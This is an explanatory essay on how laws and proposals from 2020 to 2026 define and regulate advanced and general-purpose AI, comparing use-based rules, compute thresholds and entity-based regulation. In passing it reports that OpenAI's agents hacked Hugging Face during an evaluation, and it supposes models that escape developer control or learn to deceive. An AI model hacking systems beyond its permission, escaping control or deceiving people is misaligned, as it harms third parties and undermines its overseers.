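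Driving software could also count as advanced AI if its abilities applied to other tasks. A network that steers a car has to recognise objects, judge distances and predict how people will move, and a kitchen robot needs the same abilities. In August 2021 Tesla announced a humanoid robot, which Musk presented as a natural use for the neural networks and computers in Tesla's cars. Some of what a driving model has learned probably carries over to a robot, but skills specific to driving, such as merging onto a motorway, don't help with tasks like folding a shirt.

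The GCRI survey shows how hard it is to decide which projects count as general AI. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company, wanted robots that could do most economically valuable work, and Fitzgerald and colleagues counted it as a general AI project. Covariant was pursuing "universal AI" that would let robots see, reason and act, and one of its founders described the goal as general AI for robotics. Fitzgerald and colleagues left it out for lack of information. They counted Vicarious, which planned to automate "more and more general tasks" until it reached general AI, though its plan has no obvious point at which the work stops being narrow and becomes general.

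A carmaker might train a driving network in 2020, retrain it two years later on videos of people doing housework, and put the result into a robot. Under a definition based on use, new rules would apply when the robot went on sale, which is late but easy to establish. A definition based on technical approach would have covered the network from the start, along with thousands of others used only for driving. A definition based on capability would apply once the network became general enough, but finding that moment would require testing it after every round of training.

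The most practical answer is probably to require developers of narrow systems to notify the regulator when they start retraining a system for a substantially different kind of task. The regulator would then decide whether stricter rules applied. Scherer's rule that companies apply again before a new use was similar, but it covered only certified products, so a company could have retrained a model in its laboratory without telling anyone. The duty to notify would not have applied to GPT-2, because it became more general as a by-product of getting better at its original task, without OpenAI retraining it for a different one.

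Legislators could also tie the definition to the best systems of the day. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. This fits what Musk feared much better than "anything related to AI" does, and it stays current because older models drop out as better ones appear. It would not have covered Tesla's driving software, which was not general-purpose.

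However, this definition would not work well in a law that required permission to train, because a developer cannot know before training a model whether it will match the best. (Later laws mostly rely on the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance.) The definition also leaves room for argument about models slightly behind the leader. Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators begin with general principles for frontier developers and add detailed rules later, partly because they assume those developers can cope with legal uncertainty. A large laboratory unsure how to comply may be able to cope, but a ten-person firm unsure whether the law applies to it is less likely to.

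### How laws define general AI in 2026

Legislators have still not settled on a definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in 19 countries and the European Union, none of which has a leading AI developer. The sample leaves out the United States and China. The paper identified 101 documents that deal with general-purpose AI (the EU's legal term for models that can do a wide range of tasks) or its particular risks, and 59 of them do not define it.

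The binding laws are the least likely to contain a definition. Only five of the 20 in the sample have one, compared with nearly half of the strategies, guidelines and other non-binding documents. Part of the reason may be that a vague or clumsy definition does no harm in a strategy paper but can lead to a lost court case when it is in a law.

Some laws can reasonably leave out a definition of AI. Schuett had advised legislators to define the risk and drop the term "AI", and a law against using AI to clone somebody's voice can describe the offence without classifying the model. Many provisions in the study are of this type, and prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumber prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one. It is harder to leave the definition out of a law on developers. If the law requires tests before release, a company has to know whether its model needs testing.

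Existing definitions would not always help. Just over two thirds of the 52 the study found do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what makes a system general. Many define "generative AI" by its output, such as text or images. Such a definition would cover a program that only draws cartoon cats but might exclude a very capable robot.

About half of the definitions describe a model, meaning the trained network, and only four clearly describe a system, meaning the finished product built around a model. Most of the rest don't clearly distinguish the two. The distinction determines who has to comply, because a duty attached to a model falls on its developer, while a duty attached to a system can fall on a business that bought the model and built something with it. Musk's sentence was clearer on this point than many of these texts because he specified developing AI.

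In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions that have a definition, a company finds out whether the rules apply by comparing its model with a written description. The other two, the EU and South Korea, also use a capability test and let a public authority designate a particular model as covered. Only the EU's definitions include all six features that Schwab and colleagues looked for, though the researchers acknowledge that they based the list partly on EU law.

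Designation would have suited Musk's purposes in 2020 better than any fixed definition. An authority could have left Tesla's driving software alone while it only drove cars, and designated it if Tesla began making it more general. It could have added GPT-3 without waiting for lawyers to agree on what "a wide range of tasks" means. Developers would have had less certainty, so the statute would have needed to limit the authority's discretion and allow appeals. The authority would also have needed to know which models existed. There was no register of them in 2020, so unless someone created one, it would have had to rely on the news.

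## The alternative of 2019 and 2020: regulating uses of AI

Most governments and companies that proposed AI rules in 2019 and 2020 wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing illness or screening job applicants, and did not try to define advanced AI. They wanted to leave much of the work to existing regulators. Under use-based rules, a company's duties depend on what its system does and to whom, so two companies with identical software may have different duties.

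### The case for regulating uses

Harm from AI usually arises when someone uses it, and the same software can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A program that compares photographs of faces can confirm that a traveller matches her passport. Connected to street cameras and a police database, much the same program can track her through a city. Regulators writing a rule for the program's developer have to treat both cases alike or guess who the customers will be, but a rule for its use can allow the passport check and restrict the cameras.

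Existing regulators also know things that a new AI agency would have to learn. A medical regulator can find out how often doctors misread scans, and a road safety agency knows how often people crash, so each can judge whether a machine would do better. Much existing law already applies to AI. For example, an employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program makes the choice.

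Most AI needs no new rules, and a law based on use would not cover a supermarket's sales forecasts. Schuett rated definitions based on use above the alternatives. A company also normally knows what use it is selling a product for.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want the law to cover large AI developers, but in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* they report the argument that use-based rules protect innovation by giving developers "the freedom to experiment".

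These arguments are strongest for narrow AI, which has a purpose from the start. In February 2020, OpenAI was training general language models and had almost nothing to sell. Musk's message covered laboratories like this, so the use-based proposals can usefully be compared with his by what each would have required of OpenAI.

### The European Commission's White Paper

The European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, published its plan, the *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence*, on 19 February 2020, two days after Musk's message. It was a consultation document, open for comment until 19 May.

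The Commission thought existing law had gaps. General EU safety law applied to products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. The law also focused on the risks present when a product went on sale, although an update could later change how the product behaved. The Commission concluded that a new law on AI might be necessary, and assumed that it would apply to "products and services relying on AI".

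Only "high-risk" applications would have new mandatory duties. To count as high-risk, an application would normally have to pass two tests:

- **Sector.** Companies or public bodies use it in a field where significant risks are likely. The law would list these fields exhaustively, and the Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
- **Use.** The particular way they use it is also likely to create significant risks, such as injury, death or a serious effect on somebody's legal rights.

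The Commission's own example of an application that fails the second test was a hospital's appointment system. The table adds other cases.

| Application | Risky sector? | Risky use? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointment system | Yes | No | No |
| Software that diagnoses cancer from scans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver assistance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that screens job applicants | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, as an exception |
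| Software that decides credit card applications | Only if the law lists finance | Yes | Only if the law lists finance |
| General language model still in the laboratory | No | No | No |

The Commission named two exceptions that would always count as high-risk. One was recruitment software and other AI that affects workers' rights. The other was remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, and other intrusive surveillance. The Commission left room for more exceptions to protect consumers.

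The Commission used a rejected credit card application to illustrate how people should oversee high-risk AI, yet finance was not among its sample sectors, so much depended on the final list. The word "significant", which appears in both tests, was a further problem. cep's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a brief from a German think tank, objected that the definition was too imprecise to give companies legal certainty. The criticism is fair, but the definition would still have given companies far more guidance than the words "advanced AI".

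The Commission's requirements for high-risk AI were fairly detailed. A maker of self-driving software, for example, might have had to:

- train it on data broad enough to cover the situations in which it could be dangerous
- keep records of how it chose the data and trained the system, and sometimes keep the data
- tell buyers what the system is for, when it works properly and how accurate it is
- make it able to cope with errors and resist attacks
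- keep people in control, perhaps by fitting a stop button or by making the car stop operating in poor visibility.

Existing transport law would still have applied, so a car maker could not have learned all its duties from this list alone.

Each duty would fall on whoever could best deal with the risk. If a hospital bought software to read X-rays, the developer would be responsible for the training data, which the hospital could not inspect. The hospital would naturally be the one to make sure doctors checked the results. Musk's wording would have placed every duty on the developer, who has no control over a hospital that ignores the instructions.

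The Commission also wanted high-risk systems checked before they went on sale, including those from foreign companies. The check might include tests, inspections and a review of the algorithms and training data, and independent bodies chosen by national governments could carry it out. The requirement was closer to Tutt's compulsory approval than to Scherer's voluntary certificate. The Commission also noted that a system that keeps learning after its sale might need repeated checks, a problem for which Scherer had no rule. Applications that were not high-risk could earn a voluntary quality label.

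None of this would have applied to OpenAI while it was training GPT-3, because it was not offering any product or service in Europe.

The rules might have affected the laboratory later, through a customer. If a German company had built a program on GPT-3 to advise patients, inspectors would have wanted records of how OpenAI chose the training data, which only OpenAI could supply. If the data fell short, one remedy the Commission suggested was retraining the system in the EU, but a small company could not have afforded to retrain GPT-3. A laboratory that hoped to sell to hospitals would therefore have had a reason to keep good records from the beginning. A laboratory with no such plans could have ignored the law, and no official would have examined its model until somebody wanted to sell a product based on it.

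### The White House guidance

The American government was more reluctant to make new rules. In January 2020 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal agencies' regulations, released draft guidance on AI. OMB (2020) invited comments until 13 March, and Musk sent his message in the middle of the consultation.

The draft *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) covered how agencies should regulate AI and placed no duties on companies. Russell Vought, OMB's acting director, told agencies to consider new regulation only after deciding that it was necessary, and to avoid a "precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard. He offered several alternatives, including voluntary standards, pilot programmes and exemptions from existing rules.

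Vought (2020) issued the final memorandum, under the same title, on 17 November. It told agencies to compare an AI system's risk with the risk of doing without it. If the system made people safer overall, regulations should presumably permit it. For example, driving software might cause one fatal accident per 100 million miles, compared with Tutt's figure of 1.13 for American roads in 2012. An agency that accepted both numbers should allow the software, even though it would still cause some deaths.

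This is a sensible way to judge a self-driving car, because there are human drivers to compare it with and many miles of data. It is much less useful for a new kind of general model, because nobody in 2020 had a record of accidents from which to estimate the chance of losing control of AI. Vought wanted regulations to be "evidence-based" and to address "specific and identifiable risks", whereas Musk's main argument was that governments could not wait for that sort of evidence.

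The draft focused on narrow AI and expressly excluded the systems Musk feared most, "more theoretical applications of 'strong' or 'general' AI." It described these as AI that might be conscious, match or outperform people across many fields, or improve its own general abilities to human level or beyond.

GPT-2 fitted neither category. It could write about almost anything, so it was hardly narrow, but it was far from matching people and could not improve itself. GPT-3 would have been just as hard to classify. The draft therefore had no clear category for the kind of system that was about to become most important.

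Vought kept the focus on narrow AI in the final memorandum but dropped the sentence that excluded general AI. This removed an explicit barrier but gave agencies nothing to do about general AI. In an appendix on assessing risk, he warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". The warning resembles Musk's fear about superintelligence, but Vought was writing about people who delegate decisions to AI applications, and he thought existing ways of managing risk remained relevant.

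A laboratory with no product would have had no duties under either version. The memorandum could not give agencies powers that Congress had not given them, and no agency was responsible for supervising the training of AI models. The memorandum required agencies to report by May 2021 on their legal authority over AI and on the AI-related information they collected from the companies they regulated. These reports would have shown the White House what the government already knew, but not what OpenAI was building, because no agency regulated OpenAI as an AI developer.

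### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Some members of Congress wanted binding rules because they were worried about discrimination. In April 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and Representative Yvette Clarke led the effort in the House. In his speech introducing the bill, Wyden (2019) said algorithms could decide whether Americans got a job or a mortgage, or went to jail, and that when they went wrong the victims were too often women or people of colour.

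The bill would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write rules making companies assess their high-risk automated decision systems. Companies would have had to examine each system and its training data for effects on accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security, and correct the problems they found. The requirement would have covered both new systems and those already in use, whereas Scherer's act would have presumptively exempted existing systems.

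The bill applied across sectors to companies under the FTC's jurisdiction that had average annual receipts above $50 million or held personal information on more than a million people or devices. It also covered companies of any size that trade in personal data. A retailer, a car maker and a social network could all fall under the same rules, which makes this the closest of the use-based proposals to Musk's "all orgs". Tesla, with more than $24 billion in revenue in 2019, was far above the receipts threshold. However, banks were outside the FTC's jurisdiction, so the bill would have missed many of the mortgage decisions that Wyden complained about.

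The size thresholds partly address the complaint that regulation crushes small firms, but they poorly identify who might build dangerous AI. OpenAI had very little revenue from customers in early 2020. It might have met the threshold for personal information, since text copied from the web contains details about millions of people, but the bill's main duty concerned systems that made or assisted decisions affecting consumers, and a language model in a laboratory was not used for such decisions. At most, OpenAI might have had to assess how well it protected the personal information it held. The bill would not have required it to test whether a model was controllable.

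Critics thought the bill already went too far. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, called the bill's definition of a high-risk system broad and said Congress would do better to study the subject than to embrace "the precautionary principle". Musk had also wanted study before rules, but he expected the study to lead to regulation.

The U.S. Senate bill, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, died in committee. Senators sent a later version, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, to the same committee.

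### Google, IBM and the German commission

Google's chief executive wanted different rules for different industries. In *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, published in the Financial Times on 19 January 2020, he wrote that there was "no question" that AI needed regulation (Pichai, 2020). He thought existing rules were a good starting point for AI in medical devices, but that self-driving vehicles would need new rules, which should weigh "all relevant costs and benefits". He also said that any company developing AI tools should adopt principles and rigorous reviews, but he did not call for a law requiring this.

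In its comments on the White House draft, Google (2020) agreed that rules should depend on the context and rejected a "one-size-fits-all" approach. One of its recommendations would have affected laboratories. For example, before publishing a program that reads lips, researchers should consider how it might help people with impaired hearing and how somebody might use it for surveillance. Such a review would have been useful for GPT-2, but Google offered it as good practice, and each company would be reviewing its own work.

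Google had an interest in the outcome because its parent company owned DeepMind, one of the few large laboratories openly trying to build general AI. Rules for medical devices and cars would not have applied to most of DeepMind's research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) remarked that Silicon Valley executives were embracing regulation as long as it was on their terms. Google's interest does not make Pichai's argument wrong, and Musk, who had left OpenAI and criticised it, had interests too.

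IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, published the same month, distinguished "providers", which contribute research, tools and the like, from "owners", which train or run the models in commercial use. One company could be both. Providers and owners would each appoint an official responsible for trustworthy AI and make an initial assessment of how much harm a system could do, considering its intended use, its users, how much they relied on it and how autonomously it operated. High-risk uses would need a detailed assessment that auditors could check. Companies would also disclose what their AI was for, explain its important decisions and test it for bias.

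Under IBM's plan, a laboratory with nothing on sale could have counted as a provider because it contributes research. It would then have needed a responsible official and an initial assessment. The assessment would have revealed little, because a model with no intended use, no customers and no automated decisions would have looked low-risk on every one of IBM's measures, and IBM thought a "cursory" appraisal was enough for low-risk systems.

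IBM also preferred agreed standards to new AI-specific requirements. Governments could limit the liability of companies that followed the standards, an incentive similar to the one in Scherer's act. IBM reported that 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred "precision regulation", while fewer than 10% in either place supported broad regulation of technology. This is weak evidence of public support, because "precision" is a favorable name for IBM's own policy.

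Other executives were closer to Musk on timing. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Microsoft's Brad Smith said the world "should not wait for the technology to mature" before regulating AI, according to CIO Dive.

The German government appointed a Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 and gave it a year to recommend rules. In its 2019 opinion, the commission held that ethical principles could not replace regulation. It treated AI as one kind of "algorithmic system", so a lender using a simple formula would face the same questions as one using a neural network, and regulators would not need to decide which of them was using AI.

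The commission proposed five levels of regulation based on how much harm a system could do. Systems at the lowest level would face no special rules. Higher levels would have stricter conditions and give officials more ways to check the systems. The highest level would be a full or partial ban, for applications with "unacceptable potential for damages", as Germany's data protection authority, BfDI, summarised it.

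This scheme would have been easier to extend to Musk's fears than the White Paper's, because it did not depend on a list of sectors. A government that thought superintelligence could kill everyone could have put it at the top level and banned it. But the levels were for applications, and a model still in training is not yet an application. To cover such models, the Germans would have had to treat training itself as something that could cause harm.

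### Development with nothing on sale

All of these proposals would have placed almost no requirements on a laboratory like OpenAI until somebody used its work. Anyone who feared an irreversible accident in the laboratory would consider this a serious omission.

General models also make it difficult to list uses in advance. After the release of ChatGPT, Jérémie Harris, who advises governments on AI risk, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count everything people might do with such a system, which might help in a hospital one day and in space exploration the next. He said that regulators who dealt with each use as it appeared would be playing "whac-a-mole", and that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model", according to evidence published by openparliament.ca.

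The natural reply in early 2020 was that general AI did not exist. American Action Forum's *AI Regulation and the Administration* (2020) responded to calls for regulation from Musk and others by first separating narrow AI, such as translation and weather forecasting, from general AI. Narrow systems were already affecting people's jobs, loans and liberty, while a licensing system for superintelligence would have applied to no one. A legislature with limited time therefore had good reason to start with visible harms.

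This is a convincing argument against restricting laboratories in 2020, but a much less convincing one against monitoring them. Someone had to notice when general models became powerful enough to need rules, and none of the use-based plans made anyone responsible for this. A short annual form would have taken the few large laboratories little effort to complete, and governments would have learned about GPT-3 from it before the model's release.

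By November 2022, models like GPT-3 had moved to the forefront of the European debate, according to *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022). Legislators were still negotiating the EU AI Act, which had grown out of the White Paper, and they had to make room for systems that the two-part test had not been designed for. Engler thought they had overcorrected and were paying too little attention to how organisations used high-risk AI.

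### The case for use-based rules now

Use-based regulation still has advocates. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in a passage reprinted by Willison (2024) that a model's developer cannot ensure that nobody will misuse it, any more than the maker of a web browser or a word processor can. He also argued that if the law makes developers liable anyway, only big companies with large legal departments will be able to build general models. Howard would instead regulate the use of AI in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, where it can do the most damage.

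He is right that a developer cannot control every customer, especially after publishing a model for anyone to download. But his comparison to a word processor has become weaker as AI has begun to act on its own. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so there was no customer to hold responsible.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) instead criticizes plans to test models before release. It argues that a test would have to anticipate every harmful task, every setting in which the model might work and every tool it might use, including tools that do not exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in the real world, closer to the way governments supervise drivers and doctors.

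Harris started from the same fact, that nobody can list all the uses of a general model, and concluded that governments must regulate the model. The two conclusions are compatible. If a medical chatbot begins giving bad advice after an update, monitoring can catch the problem and the hospital can switch the chatbot off. But monitoring after release is too late for a model that can escape its developer's control during testing. Testers can at least check for that ability before release, even if they miss much else.

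Use-based rules could also cover more of the work done in laboratories than they could in 2020. AI developers now use their own models to help build the next ones, which makes them deployers as well as developers. A legislature could treat AI research as a risky sector and the use of a powerful model to train its successor as a risky use. The White Paper's two-part test would then cover the leading laboratories without a definition of advanced AI, although it would not cover a developer's first powerful model until the developer used it.

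## Later laws that place duties on developers

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, and legislators stopped treating general AI models as a theoretical subject. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. In May Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models. The EU's negotiators, who had started from a list of risky uses, added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act.

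Lawmakers still had to decide which developers these laws would cover. Most chose training compute as the criterion, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) gives the main reasons: models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, outsiders can verify the figure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts.

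The table sets out six measures as they stand in December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (October 2023) | Companies training, or intending to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests | Commerce Department | None of its own | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
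| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan before training, means of shutdown, audits | State attorney general | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
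| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as SB 53, after amendment | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State attorney general | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | Takes effect in January 2027 |
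| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of models of at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet the ministry's criteria | Assess and reduce risks, monitor for incidents, report to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines |

### The first thresholds

President Biden's executive order defined the models it covered in two ways. The first definition described a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at dangerous tasks, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or evading human control. Two companies acting in good faith could easily have disagreed about whether a model met it. The second was a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote a replacement. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained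 mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

The order required companies to tell the government about their work while they were still doing it, which is very close to what Musk had called insight. It did not forbid anyone to train or release a model. Because it was an executive order and not a statute, Trump could cancel it himself, and he did so on his first day back in office, before the government had learned much from it.

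The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", but the developer may try to show otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its test results, training data and number of users, and can change the threshold as technology improves. Under the American order, a general model just below the threshold had no reporting duties, however capable it was.

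In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The National Law Review reported that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun. So although the EU planned in 2020 to regulate uses and had no plan for general models, its rules for developers of general models already apply, before most of its rules on high-risk uses.

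### Which laws reach a given model

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens).

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter during training takes about four more.

Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

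6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This amount of training compute is more than twice the EU's threshold and about a quarter of the American one. If the developer offers the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. If this is the developer's largest model, the developer has no duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the South Korean safety rules, and would have had none under SB 1047 or Biden's order. To exceed 10^26 operations, the developer would have to train the same model on about 84 trillion tokens.

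OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, using roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold and a three-hundredth of the American one. If a legislature had taken up Musk's call in February 2020 and adopted either of today's thresholds, the law would have covered no developer, not even OpenAI. GPT-3 would have fallen only under the EU's lighter duties for all general-purpose models, which include technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines apply those duties from about 10^23 FLOP.

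A fixed threshold therefore has to suit its time, and legislators can cover too few models or too many. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 guarded against covering too few. It applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* one that could be expected to perform as well as a model of that size did in 2024. As Bullock and colleagues explain, the second test would have covered later models that reached the same ability with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators guarded against covering too many models by dropping this test and requiring that training also cost more than $100 million. If the price of compute fell by three quarters, a training run that cost $120 million in 2024 would cost $30 million and no longer be covered, although the model would be no less capable.

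### California's veto and the state laws that followed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 came closer to what Musk had asked for than any other American bill of its time. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. According to the California Assembly's summary, the bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the work.

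Musk endorsed the California bill on 26 August 2024. He called it "a tough call" but wrote that "California should probably pass" the bill, and added that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. OpenAI opposed it. By then Musk had his own AI developer, xAI, which the law would have covered once it trained a large enough model. His support for a specific bill that would have bound his own company is the best evidence that he meant what he wrote in 2020. It also makes his 2026 proposal that rivals review one another's models a bigger change of mind.

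Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. He objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). This repeats the argument for use-based rules and misses the point of the bill. SB 1047 would have placed duties on the developer, not on someone asking a chatbot for a recipe, because a dangerous ability would be in the model whatever the customer asked for. Yet in the same veto message, Newsom accepted Musk's point about timing, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

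Newsom then asked a group of scholars for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025), informed a milder bill, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. A developer that meets only the compute test must publish a short report on each new model. One that also earns more than $500 million a year must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also protects employees who disclose dangers, and a state department will recommend updates every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

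SB 53 sets no standard for the frameworks. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with the risks. A developer with weak precautions could comply by describing them accurately. Publication still has some value, because the attorney general can hold a company to what it has published, and customers and journalists can compare frameworks. But the requirement is much weaker than Tutt's proposal for an agency that could have refused approval.

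The penalty is also small for firms of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue risks a fine of $1 million per violation in California, or 0.005% of that revenue. Under the EU's rules, it could owe $600 million.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it into line with SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows. The state is also setting up an office for AI developers inside the department that supervises banks and insurers.

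ARI counts three states with laws of this type, and the third is Illinois. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 315 in the spring of 2026 to increase transparency in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The argument for covering large developers

These measures all apply a compute threshold first and only then sort developers by revenue. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that legislators should start with the firm instead.

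They thought training compute was already becoming a poor guide to ability. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. Its results improve when it has longer to think, and the compute it uses to think doesn't count as training compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many of the leading models at programming, and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

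Training compute is also getting harder to count. Developers first train a model to predict text and then improve it with further training, which in 2025 took perhaps 10% to 20% of the total compute. Suppose the first stage uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the second accounts for 15% of the whole. The total is then 9 × 10^25 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06 × 10^26, and the model exceeds the threshold only if the law counts both stages. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised harder cases, such as whether a developer should count a failed run that it had to restart, or the compute it used to generate artificial training data. They also asked whether the law would apply to a more efficient successor that a covered model designed and that needed little compute. Legislators can answer such questions, but states may answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the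 threshold.

A law could avoid counting by naming a dangerous property directly, such as a tendency to deceive people. But a developer that never tested for deception would have no evidence that the law applied to it, which would give developers a reason not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan called this incentive perverse. Their objection is strong because the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about these dangers.

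Some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or hire a saboteur. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold, on a task none could do alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also disliked rules on how AI is used. If a model learns during training to deceive, a bank that buys it is unlikely to notice and may be the victim. They also doubted that rules on use would be less burdensome. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments from businesses that used AI in decisions affecting people's access to jobs, credit and other services. Read literally, it might have applied to an employer that posted a job advertisement on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the post. Texas judges might have rejected that reading, but businesses could not have been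 sure they would.

Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research in the last calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means developing models with the express or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. A company that spent $800 million last year and has budgeted $1.2 billion for this year would already be covered, possibly before it had trained a large model.

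They had banking regulation in mind. It makes sense to approve drugs individually, because a drug that has already shipped does not become more dangerous when its maker changes its procedures. But regulators supervise the whole bank, since mismanagement elsewhere in it can make a safe account risky overnight. AI developers look more like banks because they keep changing their models after release. A supervised developer could regularly report any new abilities it had found in its models, and nobody would have to decide whether the latest update counted as a new model.

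The proposal excludes narrow systems, such as programs that process insurance claims or recognise faces. It also does not specify the duties, which could range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. The two people who made the proposal were not sure they would agree on what the duties should be.

### Evasion and small developers

A company could try to avoid a $1 billion spending trigger by dividing itself into subsidiaries. A group that spent $1.2 billion, for example, might have three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law by treating companies under common control as one. They also thought an attempt would be obvious because only five to ten American firms were at the frontier.

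That answer is good for subsidiaries but less convincing for separate companies that share the work, for example if one pays for the data and experiments and an independent partner pays for the final training. A company could also book research as product development. The definition of covered research partly depends on the company's aims, which it can play down. The word "foreseeable" helps, but lawyers would argue over its meaning.

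Capable models from developers that spend little are a more serious problem for these thresholds. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which competed with OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training compute was 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. This excludes earlier research and experiments, so the company's full spending was much higher, but the example counts against both compute and spending thresholds.

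Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that their spending trigger would cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to many firms. They wrote that they had no "very good answer" for developers behind the frontier, and recommended heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They still thought the leading firms would need their own rules, because new dangers would appear there first. This seems right, so a spending trigger can only be part of a law.

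Combining triggers does not necessarily help. ARI's plan covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer that meets only one condition is exempt, so the combination spares small companies but adds a second way to miss a dangerous one. Under the plan, the regulator would review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with a test of ability. The EU's power to designate a model addresses the problem more directly, if officials learn of the model in time.

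### The federal dispute and the FRONTIER Act

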